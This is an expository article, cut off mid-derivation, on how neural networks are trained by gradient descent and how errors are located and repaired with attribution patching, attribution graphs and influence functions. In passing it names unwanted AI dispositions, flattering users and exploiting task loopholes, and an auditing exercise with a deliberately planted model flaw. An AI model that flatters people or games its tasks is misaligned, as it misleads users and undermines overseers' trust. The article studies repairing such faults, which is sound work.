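# Inspecting and Correcting Neural Networks After Gradient Training

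## Gradient training, smoothness, and what counts as finding or fixing an error

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. An algorithm sets the weights by starting from random values and repeatedly adjusting them to give better outputs on a collection of examples. For nearly all current networks, including the large language models behind chat assistants, this algorithm is gradient descent. A trained network can still make errors. For example, a language model may give an outdated fact or recite a private address from its training data. Finding the source of such an error and changing the weights to remove it is now its own field of research, and most of its tools come from the same calculus that trains the network.

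### Training by gradient

Write the network as f(x; w), where x is the input (an image, say, or a stretch of text) and w is the list of all the weights. A loss function ℓ scores how far an output lies from the wanted output y, and training lowers the average score over n examples:

L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

For a language model, the loss on a piece of text is usually the sum of −log p over its tokens (words or fragments of words), where p is the probability the network assigned to the token that actually came next. The gradient ∇L(w) is the list of first derivatives of the loss, one per weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises and the others stay fixed. A step of gradient descent moves every weight a little way against its derivative:

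new w = w − η∇L(w)

Here η is a small positive number called the learning rate or step size. In practice, each step uses the average loss over a small batch of examples instead of the whole collection. This is called stochastic gradient descent.

Backpropagation computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight in one backward sweep, however many weights there are. Estimating the derivatives by changing one weight slightly and running the network again would take billions of runs per step for a network with billions of weights. In backpropagation, the forward pass runs the network and stores the intermediate values. The backward pass then goes through the same operations in reverse order, using the chain rule to compute how sensitive the loss is to each value. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, work through the function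 y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂) at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 5. The variable x₁ affects y through the logarithm, which contributes 1/2, and through the product, which contributes 5, so its derivative is 5.5. The variable x₂ affects y through the product, which contributes 2, and through the sine, which contributes −cos 5 (about −0.28), so its derivative is about 1.72. A single backward sweep produces both derivatives.

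Computing the whole gradient with a backward pass takes less than six times as many operations as computing the function itself, and typically two or three times as many. On a benchmark function with 50 variables, Baydin and colleagues found that this took about twice as long as running the function, while changing one variable at a time and rerunning the function took nearly 29 times as long. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) credits Phil Wolfe with observing that the ratio of gradient operations to function operations does not depend on the number of parameters, which is known as the cheap gradient principle. The backward pass needs the function's intermediate values, so the software must either use memory to store them or recompute them.

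The backward pass also gives derivatives with respect to the input and every activation. An activation is a number or vector that the network computes internally for a particular input. Unlike the weights, which are fixed after training, activations change with the input. The input derivatives are of little use in training, but an investigator can get them with almost no extra computation.

### What "smooth" means, and where it is only approximate

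A loss is smooth, in the sense that matters here, if a small change to the weights makes a small change to the loss and the gradient predicts that change well. For a small change δ,

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + δ·∇L(w)

and the error in this estimate grows with the square of the size of δ and with the curvature of the loss, which the second derivatives (the Hessian) measure. Some of this smoothness is there by design. *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) analyses a common type of layer that rescales activations batch by batch, and shows that it tightens the bound on how much the loss can change in a step and, under mild assumptions, makes the gradient more predictive. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017) reports that as networks get deeper their loss landscapes turn from nearly convex to chaotic, and that skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output,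 prevent this. Designers adopted such parts because deep networks train badly without them. Nobody adopted them to make repairs easier.

Many networks are not smooth. A common component, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, outputs max(0, x). Its slope is 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x, but it has a kink at 0, where the slope is undefined. Software libraries such as PyTorch use 0 there by convention. In exact arithmetic, training never lands on the kink, with probability one, so the choice of slope there has no effect. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) tested whether the choice matters on a real computer in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*. They trained two copies of a small digit classifier from the same starting weights on the same batches, with slope 0 at the kink in one copy and slope 1 in the other. The copies were identical until step 65, when the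 input to one unit rounded to zero, and differed after that. For a network with three hidden layers, the two conventions gave different gradients somewhere in the dataset for 40% of the random weight settings they drew at 32-bit precision, none at 64-bit and all at 16-bit. Slope 0 also gave the most stable training, so the usual convention is sensible, and the kinks seem to be a minor problem compared with curvature.

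Gradient descent can diverge when its steps are too long for the curvature of the loss. On the one-dimensional loss ½ax², which has curvature a, a gradient step of size η turns x into (1 − ηa)x. If a exceeds 2/η, the multiplier drops below −1 and each step overshoots the minimum by more than the one before. A direction of curvature 20 therefore converges at η = 0.09, where the limit is about 22, but diverges at η = 0.11, where the limit is about 18. Classical theory guarantees a steadily falling loss only while the sharpness, the largest curvature in any direction, stays below 2/η.

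In real training, the sharpness does not stay below 2/η. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks using the full dataset at every step and found that the sharpness climbed to about 2/η and hovered there. The loss fluctuated over short spans but fell over long ones. When they instead followed the gradient in vanishingly small steps, the sharpness of one image classifier rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6.

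In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the real training dynamics of language models with those of a quadratic model, which is the estimate above plus a curvature term. They used more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs. The quadratic model failed in every setting they tried because the loss curved downwards in some directions. Along those directions, the quadratic model's weights grow without limit at any step size, whereas real training stayed stable. With that effect removed, many runs were still close to the largest step size at which the quadratic model is stable, but runs with small batches or a low enough learning rate were not. The largest network they tested had 787 million weights, which is small by current standards, so extending these results to the biggest models is a guess.

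In these experiments, the derivative is correct at the point where it is computed, but extrapolation over many steps breaks down. Somebody repairing a trained network therefore needs to check a computed change to the weights by running the changed network, and this check matters more as the change gets larger.

### The parts of a transformer

Most work on large networks concerns the transformer, the design behind current language models. This description follows *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A table called the embedding turns each token into a vector. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum at each token position to which every layer adds its output. After the last layer, a matrix turns the sum into a score for each possible next token. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 layers and a residual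 stream of 12,288 numbers per position.

Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer consists of several heads in parallel, each of which carries information from some positions to others. For position i, a head computes proportions Aᵢⱼ over the positions j up to and including i, and adds W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ to the stream at i, where xⱼ is the stream at position j. The matrices W_V and W_O determine what the head carries, and other matrices determine the proportions. An MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, applies a ReLU or a similar function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get the vector it adds back to the stream. The numbers in the middle are the layer's neurons.

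Because the stream is a sum, an investigator can isolate what a single head or MLP layer contributed to it. The 2021 paper reports good progress on heads but much less on MLP layers, which are the layers that weight-editing methods mostly change. The stream's limited size is another problem. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers have 100 neurons for every dimension available to carry their results.

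In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied how a network can store more features than it has neurons, or dimensions. They assumed that a network represents a feature of its input (that a picture contains red, that a text is in French) as a direction in activation space, and that the vectors of active features add up. A space of d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for far more that are nearly perpendicular. Storing the extra features by using such overlapping directions is called superposition.

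In their simplest experiment, a small network had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the trained network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four, as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbour. This interference does little harm as long as the features rarely occur together, but it makes inspection harder because single neurons then respond to several unrelated things (they are "polysemantic"). How much of this carries over to real networks was "very unclear", according to the paper. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026)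 suggests that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition. If so, an error about an obscure fact would tend to be represented along the most heavily shared directions.

Developers also change networks after the main training run. Fine-tuning is further gradient training on a smaller set of examples, and full fine-tuning can change every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) restricts the change. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains only an added product BA, so that the layer uses W₀ + BA, where B has r columns, A has r rows and the rank r is small. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original network. For a matrix of 12,288 by 12,288, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers, while LoRA with r = 4 adjusts 98,304. On GPT-3 this cut the file for each fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and in the paper's tests the quality was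 about as good as full fine-tuning or better. A low rank limits the number of directions in which the matrix changes, but the layer's output still changes for every input x where BAx is not zero, which in practice is nearly every x.

### Errors without a line number

A bug in ordinary software can usually be traced to a line that somebody wrote. Another programmer can step through the program until the wrong value appears, then rewrite the line knowing what the surrounding code is for. Some bugs arise only from the interaction of several parts, but somebody still wrote each part for a purpose. Dario Amodei contrasts this with language models in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. (He heads Anthropic, the AI company where both transformer papers above originated.) He writes that a delivery app lets customers tip because somebody programmed it to, whereas nobody can say precisely why a usually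 accurate model makes a particular mistake. He quotes his colleague Chris Olah as saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". *Grown, Not Crafted*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, draws the same contrast, though it is disputed whether the resulting matrices are inscrutable in principle.

Learned errors come in several kinds, which call for different repairs. The simplest is a wrong fact, for which a known correct answer can be written down. For example, a network may give Bonn as the seat of the German parliament, which moved to Berlin in 1999. Memorised text, such as a private telephone number from the training data, may be accurate, but the network should not reproduce it at all, and there is no correct number to put in its place. A spurious cue is a regularity that held in the training examples but fails elsewhere, as when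 an image classifier recognises cows by the grass behind them and misses a cow on a beach. An unwanted disposition, such as flattering users or exploiting loopholes in a task, appears across many inputs that share no wording, and often nobody can trace it to one training example.

None of these errors needs to show up as a high training loss. A network trained on newspapers from the 1980s lowers its loss by answering "Bonn", and using the grass behind the cows as a cue also lowers the loss, which is why the network learned to do it. "Error" therefore means a departure from what people want of the network, and a gradient helps only once somebody has defined a quantity that measures the departure. For the wrong fact, this can simply be the log-probability of "Bonn" minus that of "Berlin". Nobody has a formula for flattery, so investigators use sets of examples or another model that scores the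 answers.

### Locating, inspecting and repairing

Locating an error means identifying the inputs, training examples, activations or weights responsible for it. Inspecting means working out what those parts compute. Repairing means changing the network so that the error goes away. Each can happen without the others, though people often conflate them. Fine-tuning on corrected examples may repair an error that nobody has located, and a list of the thousand weights with the largest derivatives does not explain what those weights do. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams worked out what was wrong, some of them with interpretability tools. The teams could succeed at this diagnosis without repairing the model.

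A repair has to pass four tests, which look rather different for a fact and for a disposition.

| Test | Bonn as the seat of parliament | A habit of flattery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It works on the case | The original question now gets "Berlin" | The conversation that drew the complaint now gets a frank answer |
| It carries over | Rephrased questions get "Berlin", and the river beside the parliament building becomes the Spree | Answers are frank on other subjects and in other languages |
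| It spares everything else | Bonn is still Beethoven's birthplace | The model stays polite and still praises good work |
| It lasts | "Berlin" survives further fine-tuning and prompts meant to bring the old answer back | Flattery does not return with the next round of training |

Anthropic deliberately demonstrated a change that leaves little of a model's behavior unaffected. Its researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge inside a version of their model Claude, and Amodei recounts that the model then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

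It is hard to make a repair carry over to rephrasings of the faulty case without also changing the network's behavior elsewhere. Suppose the repair is a single gradient step on the faulty case, δ = −η∇L₁(w), where L₁ is the loss on that case. To first order, the loss L₂ on another example then changes by about −η∇L₁(w)·∇L₂(w). If the two gradients point in similar directions, the second example improves too. If they are perpendicular, its loss does not change, and if they point in opposing directions, it gets worse. Ideally, the gradient for the faulty case would overlap strongly with the gradient for every rephrasing and not at all with the gradient for an unrelated example, such as one about Beethoven. Ordinary training does nothing to arrange the gradients this way, and where features share directions, there is little reason to expect it to happen by chance. The formula also doesn't cover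 whether the repair lasts, because that depends on training steps someone else will take later.

Gradient training needs a network whose loss changes gradually with its weights. This smoothness also makes it possible to compute, with little compute, derivatives that help find and repair errors. It also lets training spread what is learned over many shared weights. The central question is whether, on balance, smoothness makes learned errors easier or harder to find and fix than in a system built some other way.

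## Using derivatives to find the inputs and internal units behind an error

To find the source of a wrong answer, an investigator can start with the derivatives that the backward pass computes for the inputs and activations. But a derivative describes the effect of a very small change, and the investigator usually wants to know the effect of a large one, such as removing a word from the prompt or replacing an attention head's output.

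### Input gradients and saturation

In a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the contribution of x₁ is simply w₁x₁, and people debug such models by reading off these products. The natural analogue for a network is to multiply each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how this fails on a network with one input and one ReLU:

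f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output equals x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. The baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, is x = 0. Between the baseline and x = 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and x accounts for the whole rise because it is the only input. But gradient times input gives 0 at x = 2, because the function has saturated, meaning it has gone flat, and its slope there is 0.

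Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and multiplies by the distance covered:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the point on the line is 2α. The slope there is 1 while α is below ½ and 0 afterwards, so the integral is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, as it should be. With several inputs, the attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, computing one gradient at each.

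The result depends on the baseline. For images, the baseline is usually a black image, so a pixel that is black in the actual picture gets an attribution of zero however the network uses it, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. Completeness also doesn't determine how to divide the total among the inputs. If f is the smaller of two inputs, and they go from (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients assigns the whole rise to the first input. Another method, which averages over the possible orders of switching the inputs on, assigns ½ to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims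 and proves four other characterisations.

### Patching internal activations

Suppose a language model completes "The German parliament sits in the city of" with "Bonn". Attributions to the input can show that the word "German" mattered to this answer, but not which internal parts of the model produced the answer from that word. Activation patching is the standard experiment for finding those parts.

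1. Run the model on this prompt and record a score M, for example the log-probability of "Bonn" minus that of "Berlin".
2. Run it on a reference prompt, such as "The French parliament sits in the city of", and store the activations.
3. Run the German prompt again, but overwrite the output of one attention head with its stored value from the French run. All later layers recompute from there.
4. The change in M is the effect of that head.
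5. Repeat for every other head or neuron of interest, and average over many pairs of prompts.

Causal tracing, the best-known method for locating facts, is a variant of this. The choice of reference prompt determines what the experiment can detect. For example, a head that only marks that the answer should be a city has nearly the same output in both runs, so patching it has little effect, even if the model could not answer without it.

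Each measurement needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights. Attribution patching replaces these runs with a first-order estimate. If a is the activation on the actual prompt and a′ its value on the reference prompt, then

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

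Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every activation at once. Investigators then run the exact experiment on the units with the largest estimates. This reveals overestimates but misses units whose estimates are wrongly small, because those units are not tested.

The one-ReLU function shows both kinds of mistake. If x is an internal activation with value 2 on the actual prompt and 0 on the reference prompt, patching changes the output by f(0) − f(2) = −1, but the estimate is (0 − 2) × 0 = 0, so the search misses the unit. If the prompts are swapped, patching changes the output by +1, but the slope at 0 is 1, so the estimate is 2 × 1 = 2, twice the true effect. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports a similar overestimate in a real network. Its attribution scores for connections between components correlated only weakly with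 the exact effects (R² = 0.27) and overestimated them by a factor of about two. For the outlier it examined, the output flattened before the activation reached its patched value, as in the one-ReLU function.

### Saturated attention and other sources of error

The most important real case of saturation is attention. A head computes a score for each position, and the softmax function turns the scores into proportions by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. With two positions whose scores differ by g, the higher-scoring one gets a proportion s = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), which has slope s(1 − s) in g. At g = 6, the proportion is 0.998 and the slope is only 0.0025. If a patch lowers g by 10, the proportion falls to 0.018, a drop of 0.98, but the linear estimate predicts a drop of 0.025. So the gradient is least informative about heads that attend almost entirely to one word, and those may well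 be the heads that matter. The linear estimate can also miss a large rise in a proportion near zero. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a small proportion α becomes large only once its score has risen by about log(1/α), which is 4.6 for a proportion of 1%.

Kramár and colleagues' method, AtP\*, corrects for this by recomputing the softmax exactly after each patch to a query or key (the vectors whose product is the score) and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes. AtP\* also reduces errors that arise when a unit's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a unit raises M by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the method estimates the decrease as 9.99 instead of 9, an error of 11%, the total is 0.01 and the unit seems irrelevant. AtP\* therefore repeats the backward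 pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. On the 12-billion-weight Pythia model, most of the improvement for attention units came from the softmax correction.

Other successors change or replace the gradient. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes two of them. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs, as integrated gradients does. Relevance patching replaces the gradient with a propagation rule that keeps the total the same from layer to layer.

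Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse the error in general. For a patch δ = a′ − a, Taylor's theorem gives

error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation. One might expect to estimate this from the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function. They found that the curvature through the whole network was between 2 and 66 times larger than this local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting with the local value gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. The whole-network term takes one more backward pass, which yields δᵀHδ without anyone having to write out H. For large patches, they split δ into several steps and correct each one.

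A single-step correction doesn't change the estimate for the one-ReLU function, because the second derivative at 2 is also 0. A five-step estimate uses the slopes at 2, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. The slope is 1 at the last two points, so the estimate becomes −0.8, while the true effect is −1.

The table gives some of their results on real models. Each number is the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names.

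| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The results for facts are discouraging for anyone who wants to repair one, but the comparison is not quite fair because the name task swapped in natural alternative names, while the fact task replaced one token with a random one. Attribution patching can also rank an important component too low. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated tokens ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, so checking only the top 20 would have missed it. The correction moved it up to 12th.

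Zhang and Wang decide where to use the extra computation by dividing the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate. For the misranked head, this ratio was 1.32, above their warning threshold of 0.3. On Pythia-410M, the ratio exceeded the threshold for 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the warnings were correct.

An approach that needs less computation is to learn the errors from a few exact measurements. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt the errors of many components have the same sign. They measure a sample exactly and shift all the other estimates by the sample's median error. On Gemma-2-9B this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates exactly. The errors also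 recur from prompt to prompt within a task. Corrections learned on some factual prompts cut the error in average effects on other factual prompts by 75% to 79%. These corrections should help more in studying a type of model mistake with many examples than in studying one odd answer. *Whose Effect Is It?* still cites the adequacy of the first-order estimate as an open problem.

### Attribution graphs

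Patching ranks units but does not show how they affect one another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) maps these effects for a single prompt in an attribution graph. To get exact derivatives, the method first replaces the network with one that is easier to differentiate. Transcoders, which are trained substitutes for the MLP layers, write each layer's output as a sum of a few active features. The attention proportions and normalisation factors stay fixed at their values for the prompt, and a constant error term adds back whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce.

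On that prompt, the substitute then has exactly the same output as the original, and the input to each feature t is a plain sum over earlier features, tokens and error terms s:

hₜ = Σ aₛwₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of s, and wₛₜ is the derivative of hₜ with respect to aₛ. Each product aₛwₛₜ is one edge of the graph. Because the relationship is linear, the derivative holds for a change of any size, unless the change moves a feature across the threshold at which it becomes active. Full graphs can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune them, which typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth.

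In one example, a small model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for writing each word's first letter, and from those features to features for writing "DAG".

All of this is exact for the substitute, but not for the original network. Ameisen and colleagues compare the substitute to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges as you move away. When they ran their largest substitute for an 18-layer model without the error terms or fixed attention, its most likely next token matched the original's on half of a set of prompts that excluded the easiest ones. They also switched off features in the original network and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and its real effect. Predictions were reasonably good one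 layer after a change, but got considerably worse over further layers. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds such graphs for an image generator, also notes that an internally consistent graph may mispredict the original model, and tests its graphs by ablation in the original.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. The substitute computes with functions of a different form, so its features are hard to relate to the weights that somebody would have to edit. The team instead builds attribution graphs from pieces of the weights, so far in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters.

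Errors are particularly hard to explain with these graphs. When asked in what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this answer to the "B" in the prompt, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to that letter rather than "A" or "C", because it treats the attention proportions as fixed. The same explanation would be missing if the model had chosen wrongly. Invented answers are hard to explain for a different reason, which involves inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features that are suppressed by features for familiar names. Explaining why a model made something up requires knowing why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but by default the graph contains only active ones.

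Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of the gap in attention. An attention score is a product of two vectors, so if each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features. On the war question, the relevant heads attended to "correct answer" features on the tokens for 1945, and moving those features to another option changed the model's answer. However, these newer graphs use residual-stream features instead of transcoders, so effects through the MLP layers are no longer linear.

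Other recent methods avoid the substitute. *ADAG* (2026) builds graphs from the original neurons and uses relevance patching to make the attributions add up. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* uses a single forward pass to trace the signals that make attention heads attend where they do.

### Self-repair

Exact patching can mislead too. When an experimenter removes a unit, other parts of the network often compensate, so the output barely changes and the unit looks unimportant. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) lists three known causes of this self-repair. Backup heads take over a removed head's function. Some MLP neurons normally cancel part of what earlier layers wrote, and cancel less when there is less to cancel. Normalisation layers rescale whatever remains. For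 example, suppose normalisation divides the stream by its length, and two components contribute 3 and 4 in perpendicular directions. The length is 5, so their contributions become 0.6 and 0.8. Removing the first component raises the second's contribution from 0.8 to 1.

Edin and colleagues add a fourth cause, in attention itself. Suppose three positions have attention proportions 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0, so the head outputs 1. Removing the first position's score moves its share of attention to the second, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. Removing only the second position's score also leaves the output at 1. Removing both scores moves the attention to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

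The gradient misses these positions for the same reason. If sⱼ is the proportion on position j, and gⱼ is the derivative of the output with respect to that proportion, then the derivative with respect to the score is

sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

The first two positions have equal g, so their terms cancel, and the third has a proportion of 0. The derivative is therefore 0 for both scores that matter.

Edin and colleagues compare this to Judea Pearl's firing squad example. If two soldiers fire and either shot is fatal, stopping only one of them doesn't prevent the death, so neither seems responsible when they are tested one at a time. Their method, GIM, approximates the effect of changing several scores together by flattening the proportions during the backward pass. If the proportions in the numerical example became 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the derivative for the first score would be 0.4 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.08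 instead of 0.

A near-zero effect can therefore mean that a unit had no role in an error, or that it had a role which other units duplicate. Removing units together can distinguish these cases, but a model with 1,000 heads has about 500,000 pairs of heads to test, and many more groups of three or more. Self-repair also makes correction harder, since a model may go on answering "Bonn" after somebody has disabled a head that helped to produce that answer. To change a model's behaviour by steering attention, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of its heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads so that those could not compensate, they needed fewer than half as many.

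### Testing attributions on known errors

The early tests concerned image classifiers and saliency maps, which highlight the pixels with large attributions. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed two checks. The first was to replace a trained network's weights with random ones, all together or layer by layer, and compare the maps before and after. A map that stays the same cannot help to debug the network, because everything the network has learned is in its weights. The second was to retrain the network on shuffled labels. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), some popular methods failed, including guided backpropagation, which alters how the gradient passes through each ReLU.

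*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of these checks depends on the task. When images contained two objects and only one determined the label, both guided backpropagation and plain gradients passed. Passing also does not show that a method identifies the right pixels, because a method can pass simply by being sensitive to the weights.

Planting known errors tests attributions more directly. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), attributions could identify a spurious background that the network relied on, but could not conclusively distinguish mislabelled training examples from normal ones. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) found that the explanations they tested were ineffective for users who did not know in advance which cue to look for, especially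 when the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes indicated reliance on a spurious cue in networks that did not use it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which compares explanations from networks with and without the spurious cue, reports more favourable results for at least some methods. This is a reasonable way to rate a method, but someone investigating a deployed network rarely has a clean copy to compare it with.

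The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), from 2025, is the main recent one for language models. Its circuit-localisation track covers 12 task-model pairs, with models from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B. The track scores a method by faithfulness, which *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) defines as whether the selected part of the network recovers the full model's behaviour on a task.

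The reported results are hard to reconcile. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) describes plain attribution patching as close to the state of the art on MIB. Edin and colleagues claim the best results for GIM. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which trains its attribution scores instead of computing them from a gradient, reports increases of 45.9% to 343% over the runner-up, depending on the model and benchmark. Zhang and Wang found GIM significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. Their result differs partly because they scored each method against the effect of patching one component at a time, which GIM is designed to depart from because of self-repair.

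MIB's tasks include choosing the right name, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Finding the circuit that produces a correct answer on these tasks is different from finding the cause of a wrong one. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) studies wrong answers directly, in models that answer from retrieved documents. Correct answers tended to have deeper, better-connected attribution graphs than unfaithful answers, whose graphs were more fragmented. The paper uses this difference to train a classifier that estimates from the graph whether an answer is faithful. The classifier can flag an answer as probably wrong, but it does not identify the head or neuron to change.

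## Tracing an error back to training examples

Patching can show which parts of a network produced the answer "Bonn", but not which training examples led the network to give it. The direct test is to remove an example, train the network again and see whether the answer changes, but that takes a full training run for every example. An influence function estimates the effect of removing an example from derivatives computed on the trained network. The technique comes from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017.

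### Deriving the influence function

Suppose training has found the weights w\* that minimise the average loss L(w) over n examples. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises L(w) + εℓ(z; w) instead. The minimum moves to w\*(ε), where the gradient is again zero:

∇L(w\*(ε)) + ε∇ℓ(z; w\*(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives H · dw\*/dε + ∇ℓ(z; w\*) = 0, where H is the Hessian of L at w\*. The weights therefore shift at the rate

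dw\*/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z; w\*)

and a score M, such as the one used in patching, changes at the rate

dM/dε = −∇M · H⁻¹∇ℓ(z; w\*)

Each example has weight 1/n in L, so removing z means setting ε = −1/n. The estimated change in M is then (1/n) ∇M · H⁻¹∇ℓ(z; w\*).

The example pushes the weights in the direction opposite to its loss gradient, ∇ℓ(z; w\*). H⁻¹ converts this push into a change in the weights. The change is small in directions where the loss curves steeply, because leaving the minimum there would greatly increase the loss on the other examples, and large in directions where the loss is nearly flat. ∇M then converts the change in the weights into a change in the answer. To rank many training examples for one wrong answer, an investigator computes H⁻¹∇M once and takes its dot product with each example's gradient.

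For example, suppose we fit a single number w to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the loss ½(w − z)². The best w is the mean, 4. The second derivative of the loss is 1, so H = 1, and the gradient for the example 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The estimated shift in w from removing this example is ¼ × 1 × (−6) = −1.5. The true shift is −2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

The estimate is too small because H includes the curvature from the example being removed. Removing the 10 leaves three of the four terms, so the curvature is ¾ and the corrected estimate is −1.5 / ¾ = −2. *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (Sun and Valaee, 2026) gives the removal formula with this corrected Hessian, which is exact here because the loss is quadratic. For a mean, the uncorrected estimate falls short by the fraction of the data removed, which is a quarter in this example but only a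 millionth for one example in a million. These estimates have more serious problems in deep networks.

### What the estimate measures in a deep network

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it. A large network has many weight settings that fit the training data equally well, so the loss has flat directions, H has no inverse, and a second training run may reach different weights. Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the gradient is not zero and the loss can curve downwards in some directions. Even if H had an inverse, nobody could compute it directly for a network with 52 billion weights, because H would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries.

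In practice, researchers replace H with G + λI. G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which includes the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs but treats the outputs as linear in the weights. It has no negative curvature, and adding a small constant λ in every direction makes it invertible. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) asked what the formula measures after this replacement in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* They showed that it estimates the solution to a different problem, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Starting from the trained weights wₛ, this problem is to minimise

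(1/n) Σ Dᵢ(f(xᵢ; w), f(xᵢ; wₛ)) + εℓ(z; w) + (λ/2)‖w − wₛ‖²

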